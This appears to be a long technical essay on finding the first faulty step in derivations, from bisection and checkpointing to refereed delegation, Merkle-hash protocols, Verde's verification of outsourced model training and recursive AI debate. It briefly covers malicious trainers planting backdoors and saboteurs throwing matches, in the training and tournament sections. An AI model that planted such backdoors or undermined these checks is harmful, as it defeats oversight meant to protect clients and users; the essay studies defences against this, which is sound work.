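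At Google, a test may fail because the machine running it is overloaded, so engineers treat a pass as conclusive but not a failure. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) found that as they repeated each test more times in an ordinary bisection, accuracy levelled off while the amount of testing kept rising. Their method tracks the probability that each change broke the test. If a version passes, the method sets that probability to zero for every change the version includes. If a version fails, the method multiplies the probability for every later change by the test's estimated rate of false failures. On more than 13,000 test breakages, this method was more accurate than ordinary bisection.

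These methods need an error rate, which developers often don't know. *Git Bayesect* (2026) estimates it during the search, from the results on either side of each possible culprit. It still assumes that results are independent, that behaviour changes only once, and that the behaviour of an old version is known.

Ordinary binary search also needs a conclusion that is definitely wrong. Henderson and colleagues allow for the possibility that there is no culprit, because the failure that started the search may not have been real.

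A single binary search can't find several faults either. In research!rsc, the first search identifies sin, and a second search with sin always optimised finds cos. In the ledger, the checker would correct line 700, redo the 324 later additions and compare the new final total with the bank's. If the totals still differed, nine more state checks on the lines after 700 would find a second faulty line.

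## When intermediate states can be checked

Binary search works on the ledger because the bank can confirm the balance after any line. Few derivations come with a record like the bank's. Without one, whether binary search works depends on four conditions.

The state must be complete, meaning it holds everything later steps use. The ledger's running total is complete because the next addition needs nothing else. But suppose the clerk also had to give each customer a discount on every tenth payment. The state would then include a count of payments per customer, and a miscount at line 300 might not affect the total until line 650. A checker who compared only totals would identify line 650 as the faulty step, even though the clerk correctly applied the rule there to a wrong count.

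A checker must be able to recognise the same intermediate state when two people write it differently. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists rechecked language models' answers to benchmark questions. They accepted equivalent mathematical expressions, and other conventions if the question allowed them. A checker who compares formulas symbol by symbol would reject a correct state written differently and then search the wrong half of the derivation.

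The checker must also be able to judge the state without replaying the steps before it, since otherwise the search saves no reading. Finally, the steps need an order in which each step relies only on earlier ones and no step changes what an earlier one established. Without this, "the state after step 500" has no fixed meaning.

### Programs, formal proofs and calculations

A deterministic program does the same thing every time it runs on the same input. Its complete state is the contents of memory and the position of the next instruction. Two correct runs have identical states after every step, and a computer can compare them bit by bit. To make this comparison, the checker needs a second run, which takes as much computation as the first.

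Some reasoning by language models is regular enough for a program to check in the same way. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) covers models that write out a search through possible states, one event at a time. A program replayed about 24,000 responses and stopped at the first wrong event in each. In 68% of these first errors, the model applied the right rule but confused a new state with one it had already reached. The program checked the events in order, which is quick for a computer.

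In a proof assistant such as Lean, the state is the list of goals still to prove, with the facts available for each. The computer checks every step, but state checks can still help an author who is stuck. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² is at least 0 for every whole number n. Lean lets the author replace this with the stronger goal that n² is greater than 0, since anything greater than 0 is also at least 0. The new goal is false for n = 0, so the author can never finish the proof. Steps work backwards from the goal, so a valid step can lead from a true goal to a false one. Trying a few values of n at each stage can show which step made the goal false.

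Substituting numbers also works for ordinary algebra. SciLogs' *A Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* gives a short derivation that solves x² + 10x = 39. The solutions are 3 and −13, and a checker can test each line by substituting either number, without reading the lines above it.

| Line | With x = 3 | With x = −13 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 10x = 39 | true | true |
| x² + 10x + 25 = 39 + 25 | true | true |
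| (x + 5)² = 64 | true | true |
| x + 5 = 8 | true | false |
| x = 3 | true | false |

The step to x + 5 = 8 loses a solution, so it is valid only if x is positive. The derivation comes from an old problem about a square with side length x, so x is positive there. The modern version doesn't state this assumption.

When each line only rewrites the same expression, a reader can check a line by substituting any number for the variable. If someone expands (x + 2)(x + 3) as x² + 5x + 5, setting x = 1 gives 12 for the original and 11 for the expansion. This works even when the notation differs, because equivalent expressions have the same value. A wrong line can match the original at the chosen number, but this is rare. Two different polynomials of degree four have the same value for at most four numbers, so a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 gives different values at least 99.6% of the time.

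Floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, is harder to check. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore reach different states without either making a mistake.

A checker may tolerate small errors, but these can add up. Suppose each step of a calculation shifts the result by 0.001 and the checker tolerates differences of up to 0.01. State checks pass up to step 10 and fail from step 11 onwards. Binary search therefore ends at step 11, although its error is no larger than any other step's and would pass if checked alone. The same problem arises with human judgements. In a run of T steps, changes of about 1/T in the probabilities of individual judgements can add up to a large change in the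 probability of the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the final probability changes by at most K times the largest change in any single judgement's probability. The number of human judgements their method needs grows with K².

### Prose, revised reasoning and agents

Prose proofs meet fewer of the conditions. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, notes that an assumption in such a proof holds until some later point that the author doesn't specify. Readers also have to guess which earlier facts a sentence relies on. In an earlier article, *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls that he himself couldn't keep track of what he had and hadn't proved when he wrote long proofs as a sequence of lemmas.

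A mathematician can sometimes test a lemma by trying examples, without reading its proof. One counterexample shows that the lemma is false, but if the lemma covers infinitely many cases, no finite number of successful examples proves it. A failed check of an intermediate state is therefore more reliable than a passed one.

If the final answer to a problem is known, a model can test a partial solution by continuing it. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a model completes the solution several times from a given point, and the score for that point is the share of completions that reach the right answer. In one illustration, two of three attempts succeed, for a score of 0.67. In another, binary search over these scores locates the first error at step 7 after three rounds. However, a partial solution that contains an error can still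 score well if the model notices and repairs the mistake.

Models that reason at length also try ideas, drop them and correct themselves, which breaks the order of the steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks*, and four said these changes of direction kept them from tracing conclusions back to their premises. In one of the paper's examples, a model subtracting digit by digit forgot to reduce the thousands digit after borrowing from it. This led to a digit of 10, which is impossible, and the model kept going back to change earlier digits. The result of a state check halfway through would depend on which version of the digits the checker took as current.

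Chen and colleagues found checkable claims in only 1,171 of 2,030 sentences from 13 pieces of model reasoning. How sure the model is also matters. While answering a baseball question, a model recalled some statistics, said it wasn't sure of them, and later treated them as established without new evidence. A summary of the intermediate state that left out the doubt would have hidden the problem.

A checker needs a rule for abandoned ideas. Yeadon and colleagues don't count it as an error if a model tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it, but they do count any false claim made along the way. How to treat abandoned ideas caused more disagreement than any other question when their annotators discussed a trial round. Under their rule, the first faulty step may be in a passage that the conclusion doesn't use, so a binary search for the source of a wrong conclusion may miss it.

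An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as web search, a file editor or email. Its state includes parts of the outside world, which may have changed by the time anyone checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat search results, sensor readings and replies from other software as answers from a black box. If the agent's log records every answer, the checker can take the answers as given and check only what the agent did with them. The log doesn't prove that an answer was genuine or that an email was delivered.

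Some answers from outside are also matters of opinion. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must exclude those with clear flaws. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the model estimates the share who would call it flawed, and a check compares this estimate with the votes of actual raters.

| Derivation | Complete state? | Comparable? | Can be judged without replay? | Ordered? |
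|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic program run | yes | yes, bit by bit | with a second run | yes |
| Formal proof | yes | yes, by computer | examples can show that a goal is false | yes |
| Algebra | if it includes all assumptions | yes, by value | yes, by substitution | yes |
| Floating-point calculation | yes | only within a tolerance | with a second run | yes |
| Prose proof | often not | needs judgement | examples can show that a lemma is false | usually, but with branches |
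| Reasoning with repairs | rarely | needs judgement | sometimes, if the answer is known | only after someone removes abandoned parts |
| Agent run | only if the log includes outside answers | needs judgement | rarely, because the world changes | yes, by time |

### Derivations with branches

Many derivations form a graph instead of a line. A theorem may rest on two lemmas, which may both use a third. To find a false lemma in such a graph, a checker can use the rule in `git bisect`, which Courtiel and colleagues describe for versions of a program. For each remaining result, the checker counts how many of the remaining results that result rests on, including itself, and how many it doesn't. The smaller count is the result's score, the number of results that checking it is certain to rule out. The checker then checks the result with the highest score instead of the midpoint.

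In this example, result 8 is the theorem, which the checker knows to be false. Result 3 is a lemma used in two places.

| Result | Uses | Rests on (including itself) | Doesn't rest on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | premises | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | premises | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

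Suppose the author made a mistake in deriving result 5 from result 3. The checker starts with result 4, which is true, and sets aside results 1 to 4. Of the remaining four, result 7 has the highest score because it depends on two of them, result 5 and itself. Result 7 is false, so the mistake is in the derivation of result 5 or result 7. Result 5 is also false, so the mistake is in its derivation, and the search ends after three checks.

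The rule assumes that everything resting on a false result is also false. This often holds for bugs in software, but a true result can rest on a false lemma. Result 4 might be true even though result 3 is false, so the checker should test result 3 before blaming the derivation of result 5. Algorithmic debugging, a method that Shapiro invented for the programming language Prolog, includes the same precaution. According to *FDG* (2021), the method arranges a computation as a tree, with the final outcome at the root and the intermediate computations below the ones that use them. The programmer says whether each result is right for its inputs. According to *Assertion checker for the C programming language*, the search ends at a procedure that gave a wrong result if it called no other procedures, or if all those it called gave right results. The bug is in that procedure.

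Choosing a result near the middle of the tree works well in practice. *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (2011) uses a set of programs to compare eleven ways of choosing the next question. The three best all try to split the tree in half, and going through the computation one step at a time comes last.

The number of checks depends on how many earlier results each result uses directly. Courtiel and colleagues prove that if no result uses more than two, some result always depends on between about a third and two-thirds of the remaining results. Checking that result rules out about a third or more of them, so 1,024 results take at most 17 checks. If results can use up to five others, the maximum rises to 38 checks.

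A checker could also turn the graph into a line by listing every result after the ones it uses, but the state halfway down the list would include every earlier result that later ones still need. With a thousand separate lemmas, the first state check would cover about five hundred of them, so a person would save no work. Software is different because a single test can cover many merged changes. Courtiel and colleagues show that adding such combined versions to any history of n versions lets a search find the bug in log2(2n) tests, rounded up. But `git bisect` doesn't always benefit from them. For a history of 511 versions, one of which merges all the others, the combined versions reduce the best possible number of tests to 10, while `git bisect` may still use 511 because its first test, which splits the versions evenly, can leave it with only the separate branches.

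If wrong results can become right again, a checker can follow a single path through the graph. *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems* (Bendík, Beneš and Černá, 2017) describes a method that takes any path from a working version to a broken one and uses binary search to find two neighbours where the first works and the second doesn't. In a derivation, this doesn't yet identify the faulty step, because the false result may also use a false result outside the path. In the example, searching the path 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 ends at results 6 and 8, but the theorem also uses result 7, which is false because of result 5.

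Bendík and colleagues also describe a search that starts at the end and checks the states 1, 3, 7 and 15 steps back until one passes. It then repeats this on the gap between the last two states it checked. It tends to find a later fault than ordinary binary search, which is useful for learning why the conclusion is wrong, but it can take up to about (log2 n)² checks. In the eight-step calculation with rounding at step 5, where ordinary binary search ends at step 2, the backward search checks states 7, 5 and 6 and ends at step 6, which caused the wrong answer.

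A prose solution doesn't come with a graph, so someone has to work out which earlier steps each step uses. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models do this for school and competition mathematics, and the three best models found roughly 90% or more of the premises. Missing a premise is worse than adding an unnecessary one, because a step can't be verified without all its premises. With the graph, a program can follow the links and mark every sound step that rests on a wrong one. In wrong solutions to school problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised 13% of such steps when it read the whole solution up to that point, and 45% with the help of the links.

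### Writing a derivation to make it checkable

An author can make intermediate states easier to check by presenting each intermediate result as a lemma with all its assumptions. A reader can then look for a counterexample without going through the proof. This takes extra writing, and Lamport warns that turning every small argument into a lemma would make the interesting results hard to find.

He recommends structured proofs instead. Every statement has a number and a justification that names the facts it uses, and a statement that needs a longer argument has its own numbered steps underneath. A reader can follow the top level and read the lower steps only for the parts they doubt. Assumptions introduced for one part apply only there.

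Lamport tries this on a four-sentence textbook proof that a function is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive there. The proof begins by choosing two points a and b in the interval, with a less than b. This choice is unjustified because the textbook allows intervals with only one point or none. The missing step is that it is enough to assume a and b are two such points and show that the function is larger at b. Expanding another step shows that the proof also relies on an unmentioned theorem, that differentiable functions are continuous. The structured version takes about 40% more space.

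For a program, the author can save checkpoints, which are copies of the memory at regular intervals. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every thousand steps requires storing a thousand copies. A checker can start from any checkpoint, recompute the steps up to the next one, and compare the results, without running the program from the beginning. The checkpoints are still only the author's claims, so agreement on one stretch doesn't show that its starting checkpoint was right.

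The author should also write down the states before anyone asks about them, because a dishonest author could otherwise make up each state to suit the question. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, a prover writes out the whole computation, a second prover points to a supposed mistake, and the referee checks only that place. Since the record already exists, the first prover can't change an earlier entry to make the questioned one look right. The author may not have to send the whole record, because a short digital fingerprint can commit the author to its contents.

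A checkpoint that leaves out an assumption can make a sound step look faulty. If the state in the algebra example is only "(x + 5)² = 64", the next line, x + 5 = 8, fails a step check, although it is valid for the side of a square. Chen and colleagues' error detector translates each step and its premises into formulas and checks the step with a solver, a program that tests whether formulas are consistent. It reports an error whenever an assumption is unstated. The detector, which also checks facts online, found 80% of the faulty sentences in their test, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. They accept the false alarms because a person reviews the flagged sentences.

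A summary that leaves out an assumption can also hide a fault. If a lemma holds only for nonempty sets and its summary omits this, a later step may apply it to an empty set, and a checker who reads only the summary won't notice. A blog post about Lamport's *How to write a 21st Century Proof* (2015) quotes him as saying that such an omission is trivial in a mathematical theorem but can mean a serious bug in an algorithm.

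### True results reached by bad steps

State checks can't detect a bad step that leads to a true result. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The result is right, so it passes a state check, but the step fails a step check because crossing out digits isn't a valid operation. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, although the right answer is 1/3.

Checking the conclusion against a known answer has the same limitation. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in physics solutions, first without the right answer and then with an answer that the prompt certified as correct. With the certified answer, the models flagged a larger share of the solutions that had a wrong answer, an increase of 30 percentage points. For solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share they flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from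 a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), so there was no evidence that the certified answer helped.

Binary search also misses such steps when the conclusion is wrong. If the student's fraction appears at step 100 of a calculation whose states first go wrong at step 700, only checking step 100 itself can find it.

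## Refereed games between two provers

A checker without an independent record like the bank's can still use binary search if two provers have worked through the same derivation and disagree about the result. The checker doesn't have to trust either of them.

Suppose two clerks, Ann and Ben, separately add up the ledger's 1,024 payments. They start from the same opening balance, but Ann ends with 71,340 and Ben with 71,240, because Ann made the mistake at line 700. A referee has time for one addition and doesn't know which clerk is right.

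The referee runs the same binary search as before, but at each line it picks, it asks both clerks for their totals and checks only whether they match. The clerks agree at the start and disagree at the end, so they must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some line. After ten questions, the referee knows that both had 48,210 after line 699, and that after line 700 Ann had 48,675 and Ben had 48,575. The payment on line 700 is 365. The referee adds it to 48,210, gets 48,575 and accepts Ben's final total.

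Computer scientists call this a refereed game. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied it to a client with a weak computer who hires several powerful servers to run the same program. The client is certain to get the correct result as long as one server is honest. They built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Their longer version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its usual name and added a protocol that needs only one round of messages but works only for a restricted class of computations.

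### Committing to a state with a hash

The state of a program may fill gigabytes of memory, so the provers send a hash of each state, a short string that a fixed formula computes from the data. With a collision-resistant hash, nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same string. If two provers send the same hash, the referee can assume they have the same state. A prover who has sent a hash also can't claim later that it stood for a different state.

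The provers build a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, so that the referee can check one word of memory without seeing the rest. For a memory of eight words, the prover hashes each word, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show that word 5 has a certain value, the prover sends that value and three hashes, which cover word 6, words 7 and 8, and words 1 to 4. The referee hashes the value, combines it with the three hashes in order, and compares the result with the root. A false value would give a different root.

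The proof grows very slowly with the size of the memory. One gigabyte is 2^27 eight-byte words, so a proof for one word needs 27 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes in total.

### The protocol, message by message

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, give a formal description of the protocol for two provers, A and B. For a program of 1,024 steps, it goes as follows:

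1. The referee and both provers know the program and the hash of its starting state. Each prover runs the program and sends the referee the hash of the final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result and the game ends.
2. If they differ, the referee asks both provers for the hash of the state after step 512. If these match, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half.
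3. After ten rounds, the referee has two neighbouring states, say those after steps 699 and 700. The provers sent the same hash for the first and different hashes for the second.
4. The referee asks prover A for an access log of step 700. This lists every word that the program reads or writes in that step, with the hashes needed to check each word against the root.
5. The referee runs step 700 with the help of the log. Every value in the log must fit the hash that both provers gave for the state after step 699. When the step writes a new value, the referee computes the new root from the same hashes.
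6. If the final root is the one that A claimed, A wins. If it isn't, or if the log fails a check, B wins.

Suppose the memory is one gigabyte and the disputed step reads two words and writes one. The two final hashes and the two hashes from each of the ten rounds take up 704 bytes. The log has three entries of a little under 900 bytes each. The referee therefore receives about 3.3 kilobytes and runs one step, although every state of the program is a gigabyte. A program of a billion steps would need twenty more rounds, which add 1,280 bytes.

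In general, for t steps, s words of memory and hashes of size k, the referee's work grows with k log t + k log s, and the provers' work grows with t + ks log t. The t term covers running the program and replaying parts of it during the search. Each prover keeps a copy of the state at the start of the remaining range, so the replaying adds up to no more than one further run (512 + 256 + … steps at most). The ks log t term comes from hashing the whole memory in every round. A prover whose result nobody disputes hashes the memory only once.

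The referee must be able to decide the last step, which here is one machine instruction. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses recursive debates in which a person judges the last narrow claim instead.

### What the guarantee needs

The right result wins if at least one prover is honest and able to redo the computation. All of an honest prover's states are right, so if both provers report the same state before the disputed step, that state is right. Starting from it, the other prover can't produce a log that leads to a wrong state without finding two inputs with the same hash.

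The honest prover must be able to answer every question, so it needs the input, the program, and enough time and memory to rerun the program. In Nehab and Teixeira's protocols, a party that doesn't answer before a deadline loses, even an honest one that has lost the data or whose server is down.

If both provers are dishonest and send the same wrong result, the referee sees no disagreement and accepts it. Provers can also make the same error by accident. If Ann and Ben both misread the same handwritten 7 at line 300, their totals match there, and Ben can win the dispute about line 700 even though his final total is wrong.

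If both provers are wrong in different ways, the referee rejects one and accepts the other's wrong result. Suppose Ben writes 10 too much at line 300 and Ann writes 100 too much at line 700. Their running totals first differ at line 300, where Ann is right, so the referee rejects Ben's final total of 71,250 and accepts Ann's 71,340, which is further from the true total of 71,240. The referee has learned that Ben made a mistake but has learned nothing about Ann's last 724 lines.

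The step that the search finds also need not be the dishonest prover's first error. If Ann knows the true total after line 768, she can report that instead of the total in her ledger. The two clerks then agree at line 768, and the search moves to the lines after it. Ann still has to get from a correct total to 71,340, so the search ends at a line where she claims a false addition, and she loses. But she may have added that line correctly in her ledger. The search is therefore reliable for choosing between two provers, but not for repairing a derivation or labelling its first faulty step.

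### More than two provers

With more than two provers, the referee can eliminate them in rounds. In each round, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's method finds a step where all the remaining provers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it, runs that step, and removes every prover whose state is wrong. Each round removes at least one prover. However, a dishonest party can register under hundreds of names, and the honest prover then has to take part in hundreds of searches.

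A knockout tournament would need far fewer rounds, but it fails because a prover can lose on purpose. A saboteur can send the correct final hash, get matched against a cheat, and then give bad answers during the search, eliminating the correct result without anyone showing it to be wrong. Honest provers therefore can't let another prover represent them just because it sent the same final hash.

Nehab and Teixeira have every prover commit to the whole run at the start. Each prover builds a hash tree whose leaves are the hashes of the states after each step, and sends the root to the referee. Provers who send the same root form a team. To compare two teams, the referee asks each for the two hashes directly below its root and checks that they combine to give the root. If the left hashes match, the first disagreement is in the right half; otherwise it is in the left. The referee repeats this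 down the tree, and for 1,024 steps it reaches a single state after ten levels.

Any member of a team can answer. An answer that doesn't fit the team's root fails the check, so a saboteur can't pass off a wrong answer as the team's, and a single honest member can always supply the right one. The number of matches the honest provers play then grows only logarithmically with the number of parties.

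Hashing the state after every instruction makes the original run far slower, so Nehab and Teixeira split the tournament into stages. In the first, the provers hash the state only once every 2^24 steps, about 17 million. When a match has narrowed the disagreement to one such interval, the provers commit to more closely spaced hashes within it, and the teams split up again if their members disagree about these hashes.

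Nehab and Teixeira tested their tournament on a program of about ten billion instructions that ran under Linux and calculated the electricity bills of a hundred households. One honest prover faced 300 dishonest ones, which had, for example, changed a household's consumption data or the final bill, and the honest prover won. Computing the first-stage hashes increased its running time from 109 to 250 seconds on one processor core, and to 163 seconds with eight cores. The tournament took nine rounds with 301 provers, while eliminating provers one at a time could have taken 300. It finished in 128 minutes with all the provers sharing one machine, and Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would take about 72 minutes if each prover had its own processor.

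### Refereeing the training of a model

Training a language model is a long computation that companies often pay others to carry out. A lazy trainer might stop early and return an approximate result, and a malicious one could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this case, so the client hires two or more trainers and a referee settles any disagreement. The paper contrasts this with cryptographic proofs, which let one untrusted party prove that it ran a program correctly but require at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network of 125 million parameters, the proof for a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

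The state after a training step consists of all the model's parameters and the data the training algorithm keeps about them. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model of eight billion parameters, which is too slow to do after every step, so the trainers save a limited number of checkpoints. When their results differ, each sends the hashes of all its checkpoints at once, and the referee picks the first checkpoint whose hashes don't match. The trainers then rerun only the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one, with more closely spaced checkpoints.

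Suppose a run has 8,000 training steps and the trainers use 20 checkpoints at each level. The first checkpoints are 400 steps apart, the next are 20 steps apart, and the last are a single step apart. Each trainer sends 60 hashes over three rounds and reruns 420 steps, or about 5% of the training. Binary search would need only 13 hashes from each trainer, but it would take 13 rounds. Hashes are small, so Arun and colleagues consider it more efficient to send up to a hundred at once. With a hundred checkpoints per level, the rerun falls to about 1% of the training, but storing the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model at a hundred checkpoints takes a few terabytes, compared with a few hundred gigabytes for twenty.

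A single training step is still too much for the referee, so the search continues inside it. The step is a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. Each trainer sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs, its outputs and its place in the graph. These hashes must combine to give the checkpoint hash that the trainer has already sent, so a trainer can't change its account between the two phases. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ, asks both trainers for its details, and settles the dispute according to what differs:

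- If the graph itself differs, the referee compares it with the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee checks which trainer's version matches the starting checkpoint or the output of an earlier operation that both trainers agreed on.
- If only the output differs, the referee reruns the operation.

The largest operation needs only dozens of megabytes of memory, while a checkpoint may be many gigabytes. Resolving one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

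### When honest provers get different numbers

Two honest trainers with different graphics processors can get slightly different results because of floating-point rounding, and even the smallest difference gives a completely different hash. A referee would then treat the two trainers as opponents and reject one of them.

Arun and colleagues' solution is RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions wherever the order affects the result. Each entry of a matrix product, for example, is a long sum. The processor can compute different entries in parallel, but it must add the terms of each sum in a set order. This gives identical results on different hardware but makes less use of the processor.

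| Model and task | Processor | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

At an overhead of 67%, two trainers together use about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run. RepOps handled only 32-bit numbers and ran on a single graphics processor, while companies train large models on many. Arun and colleagues also describe a rival method that calculates in 64-bit precision, rounds to 32 bits, and records how it rounded in the doubtful cases. This method was somewhat faster, at 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal training time, but it produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per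 training step for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. It also fails if an error is large enough to reach the digits that remain after rounding.

The other option is to tolerate small differences, as *TAO* (2025), a method for verifying neural networks, does. Small differences add up, so a fixed tolerance for each step would let a dishonest prover end up far from the right result without claiming a step that the referee would reject.

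### Disputes on blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Every computer repeats every operation, which makes computing on the blockchain very expensive. Services called optimistic rollups therefore do the work elsewhere and post only the result, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, can act as the referee. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* proves protocols of this kind secure for two or more servers.

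Arun and colleagues name Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism as services that build on refereed delegation. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), Truebit's designers came up with the game independently and later found that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had published it first. Truebit's designers ask for several midpoints per round because each round adds a message to the blockchain. Optimism hasn't always narrowed down disputes this way. Nehab and Teixeira's 2022 comparison lists it with a simpler challenge, in which the blockchain reruns the whole computation.

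Users have to wait for the period for challenges to end before they can rely on a result. To discourage pointless disputes, one proposal requires each side to pay a deposit. The winner gets back its own deposit and half of the loser's, and the system destroys the other half, so a cheat who plays both sides still loses money. Nehab and Teixeira object that the deposit has to grow with the value at stake. If it's too small, a rich attacker may find it worthwhile to delay the result indefinitely, but a deposit large enough to prevent this would let only wealthy parties challenge a false claim.

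A refereed game can also settle a dispute about the history of a blockchain. In a proof-of-stake system, people who hold the currency approve new entries, and a committee drawn from them signs the latest state. The committee changes at regular intervals, and each one signs a message naming the next. A phone wallet that has been offline for years needs to know the current committee, but a provider could lie about it. Checking everything independently requires downloading more than 500 gigabytes, which can take five days.

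In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022), the wallet questions several providers, each of which arranges the list of all past committees in a hash tree. If two roots differ, the wallet goes down both trees to the first committee on which the providers disagree, then asks each provider for the signatures that appointed it, which the dishonest provider can't supply. If the committee changes once a day, searching ten years of history takes twelve rounds. For Ethereum after ten years, Agrawal and colleagues report that their wallet software started up 9 times faster than the best existing design, with 180 times less data and 30 times less energy.

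The wallet must connect to at least one honest provider, but Agrawal and colleagues warn that an attacker may control all of its connections. They suggest connecting directly to the many computers that store the full ledger instead of to a few commercial providers.

### Random audits with penalties

A client who can punish cheating may not need a second prover. If a trainer commits to a hundred checkpoints, the client can pick one of the hundred segments at random and rerun it. This takes 1% of the training compute, while a second trainer uses at least as much compute as the first.

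A small audit like this can deter a trainer who wants to save work. If the whole run costs $100,000, each faked segment saves $1,000 and adds a 1% chance of losing the deposit. Cheating therefore loses money on average, however many segments the trainer fakes, if the deposit is more than the $100,000 cost of the run.

A trainer who would earn a million dollars by planting a backdoor in one segment has only a 1% chance of losing the deposit in an audit, so the deposit would have to exceed $100 million to make the backdoor unprofitable. In a refereed game, an honest second trainer exposes the change every time. Audits therefore suit cases where the main risk is laziness, while refereed games are better when someone could profit from one wrong step.

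The checker must choose which segments to rerun at random, as in an election audit. In Proof-of-Learning, described by Arun and colleagues, the checker instead reruns the segments where the model's parameters changed most, assuming that honest training makes small changes. A cheat who knows this rule can keep the faked changes small. Researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on this family of methods. The client must also be able to reproduce the numbers exactly, or an honest trainer may lose the deposit because of a rounding difference.

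Payments can also keep the provers in a refereed game honest. Kong (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, assumes two provers who care only about their own profit, including what the computation costs them. She designs payments under which both do best by giving the honest result, so the verifier doesn't have to check anything. The verifier must still be able to run a small check, since the threat of that check makes a false result unprofitable. The scheme assumes that neither prover has an outside reason to cheat.

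### Judging a model's accuracy

In all these games, the disputed result comes from a computation whose steps the referee can rerun. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a task to which known refereed delegation protocols don't appear to apply directly. A researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants to know which is more accurate. Finding the true answer for one protein takes an expensive laboratory experiment, and the models are black boxes, so there is no sequence of steps to search.

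Without help, a researcher who wants to measure the difference in the models' error rates to within one percentage point needs on the order of 10,000 experiments. With two competing provers, one of them honest, a single experiment is enough. The researcher picks the proteins at random and sends the list to both provers, who report the true answers and the models' predictions. If the reports agree, they are right, because one prover is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed value and uses all the values from the prover who was right about it.

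This works badly when both models are very accurate. If they differ on only one protein in a billion, a random sample will almost never contain a protein on which they differ. The researcher needs a random sample of just those proteins, and checking a single disputed value doesn't show that a prover chose the sample fairly. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman design a protocol for drawing such a sample with the provers' help. The researcher still needs only one experiment, and the chosen model's error rate is at most a small percentage higher than the better model's. But provers who know nothing about the models beforehand may have to query them on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the length of an input. They prove that no general protocol with this level of precision can avoid this exponential growth.

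## Recursive debate and flaws that neither side can find

A refereed game works because both provers can rerun the computation and the referee can rerun its last step. Nobody can rerun a legal argument or a forecast, but a person can often judge one narrow claim within it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a search that ends at such a claim. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

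In recursive debate, one debater, Alice, supports her answer with several subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, chooses the subclaim he thinks is false, and Alice has to support it with further subclaims. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge sees only the path that Bob chose through the tree of claims.

### The opponent chooses the branch

One example in the 2018 paper is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie below 512, and if she correctly says 97, she is committed to 76 from 512 upwards. Bob knows there are only 75, so he chooses the upper half. Alice then splits that half, and after ten rounds she has to claim that a single number, such as 1,001, is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and test one number. If Alice had given the right total, she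 could have answered truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

Debaters can split a long chain of reasoning in the same way. Alice states the conclusion of the first half, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. This is binary search, except that Bob's choice replaces the state check.

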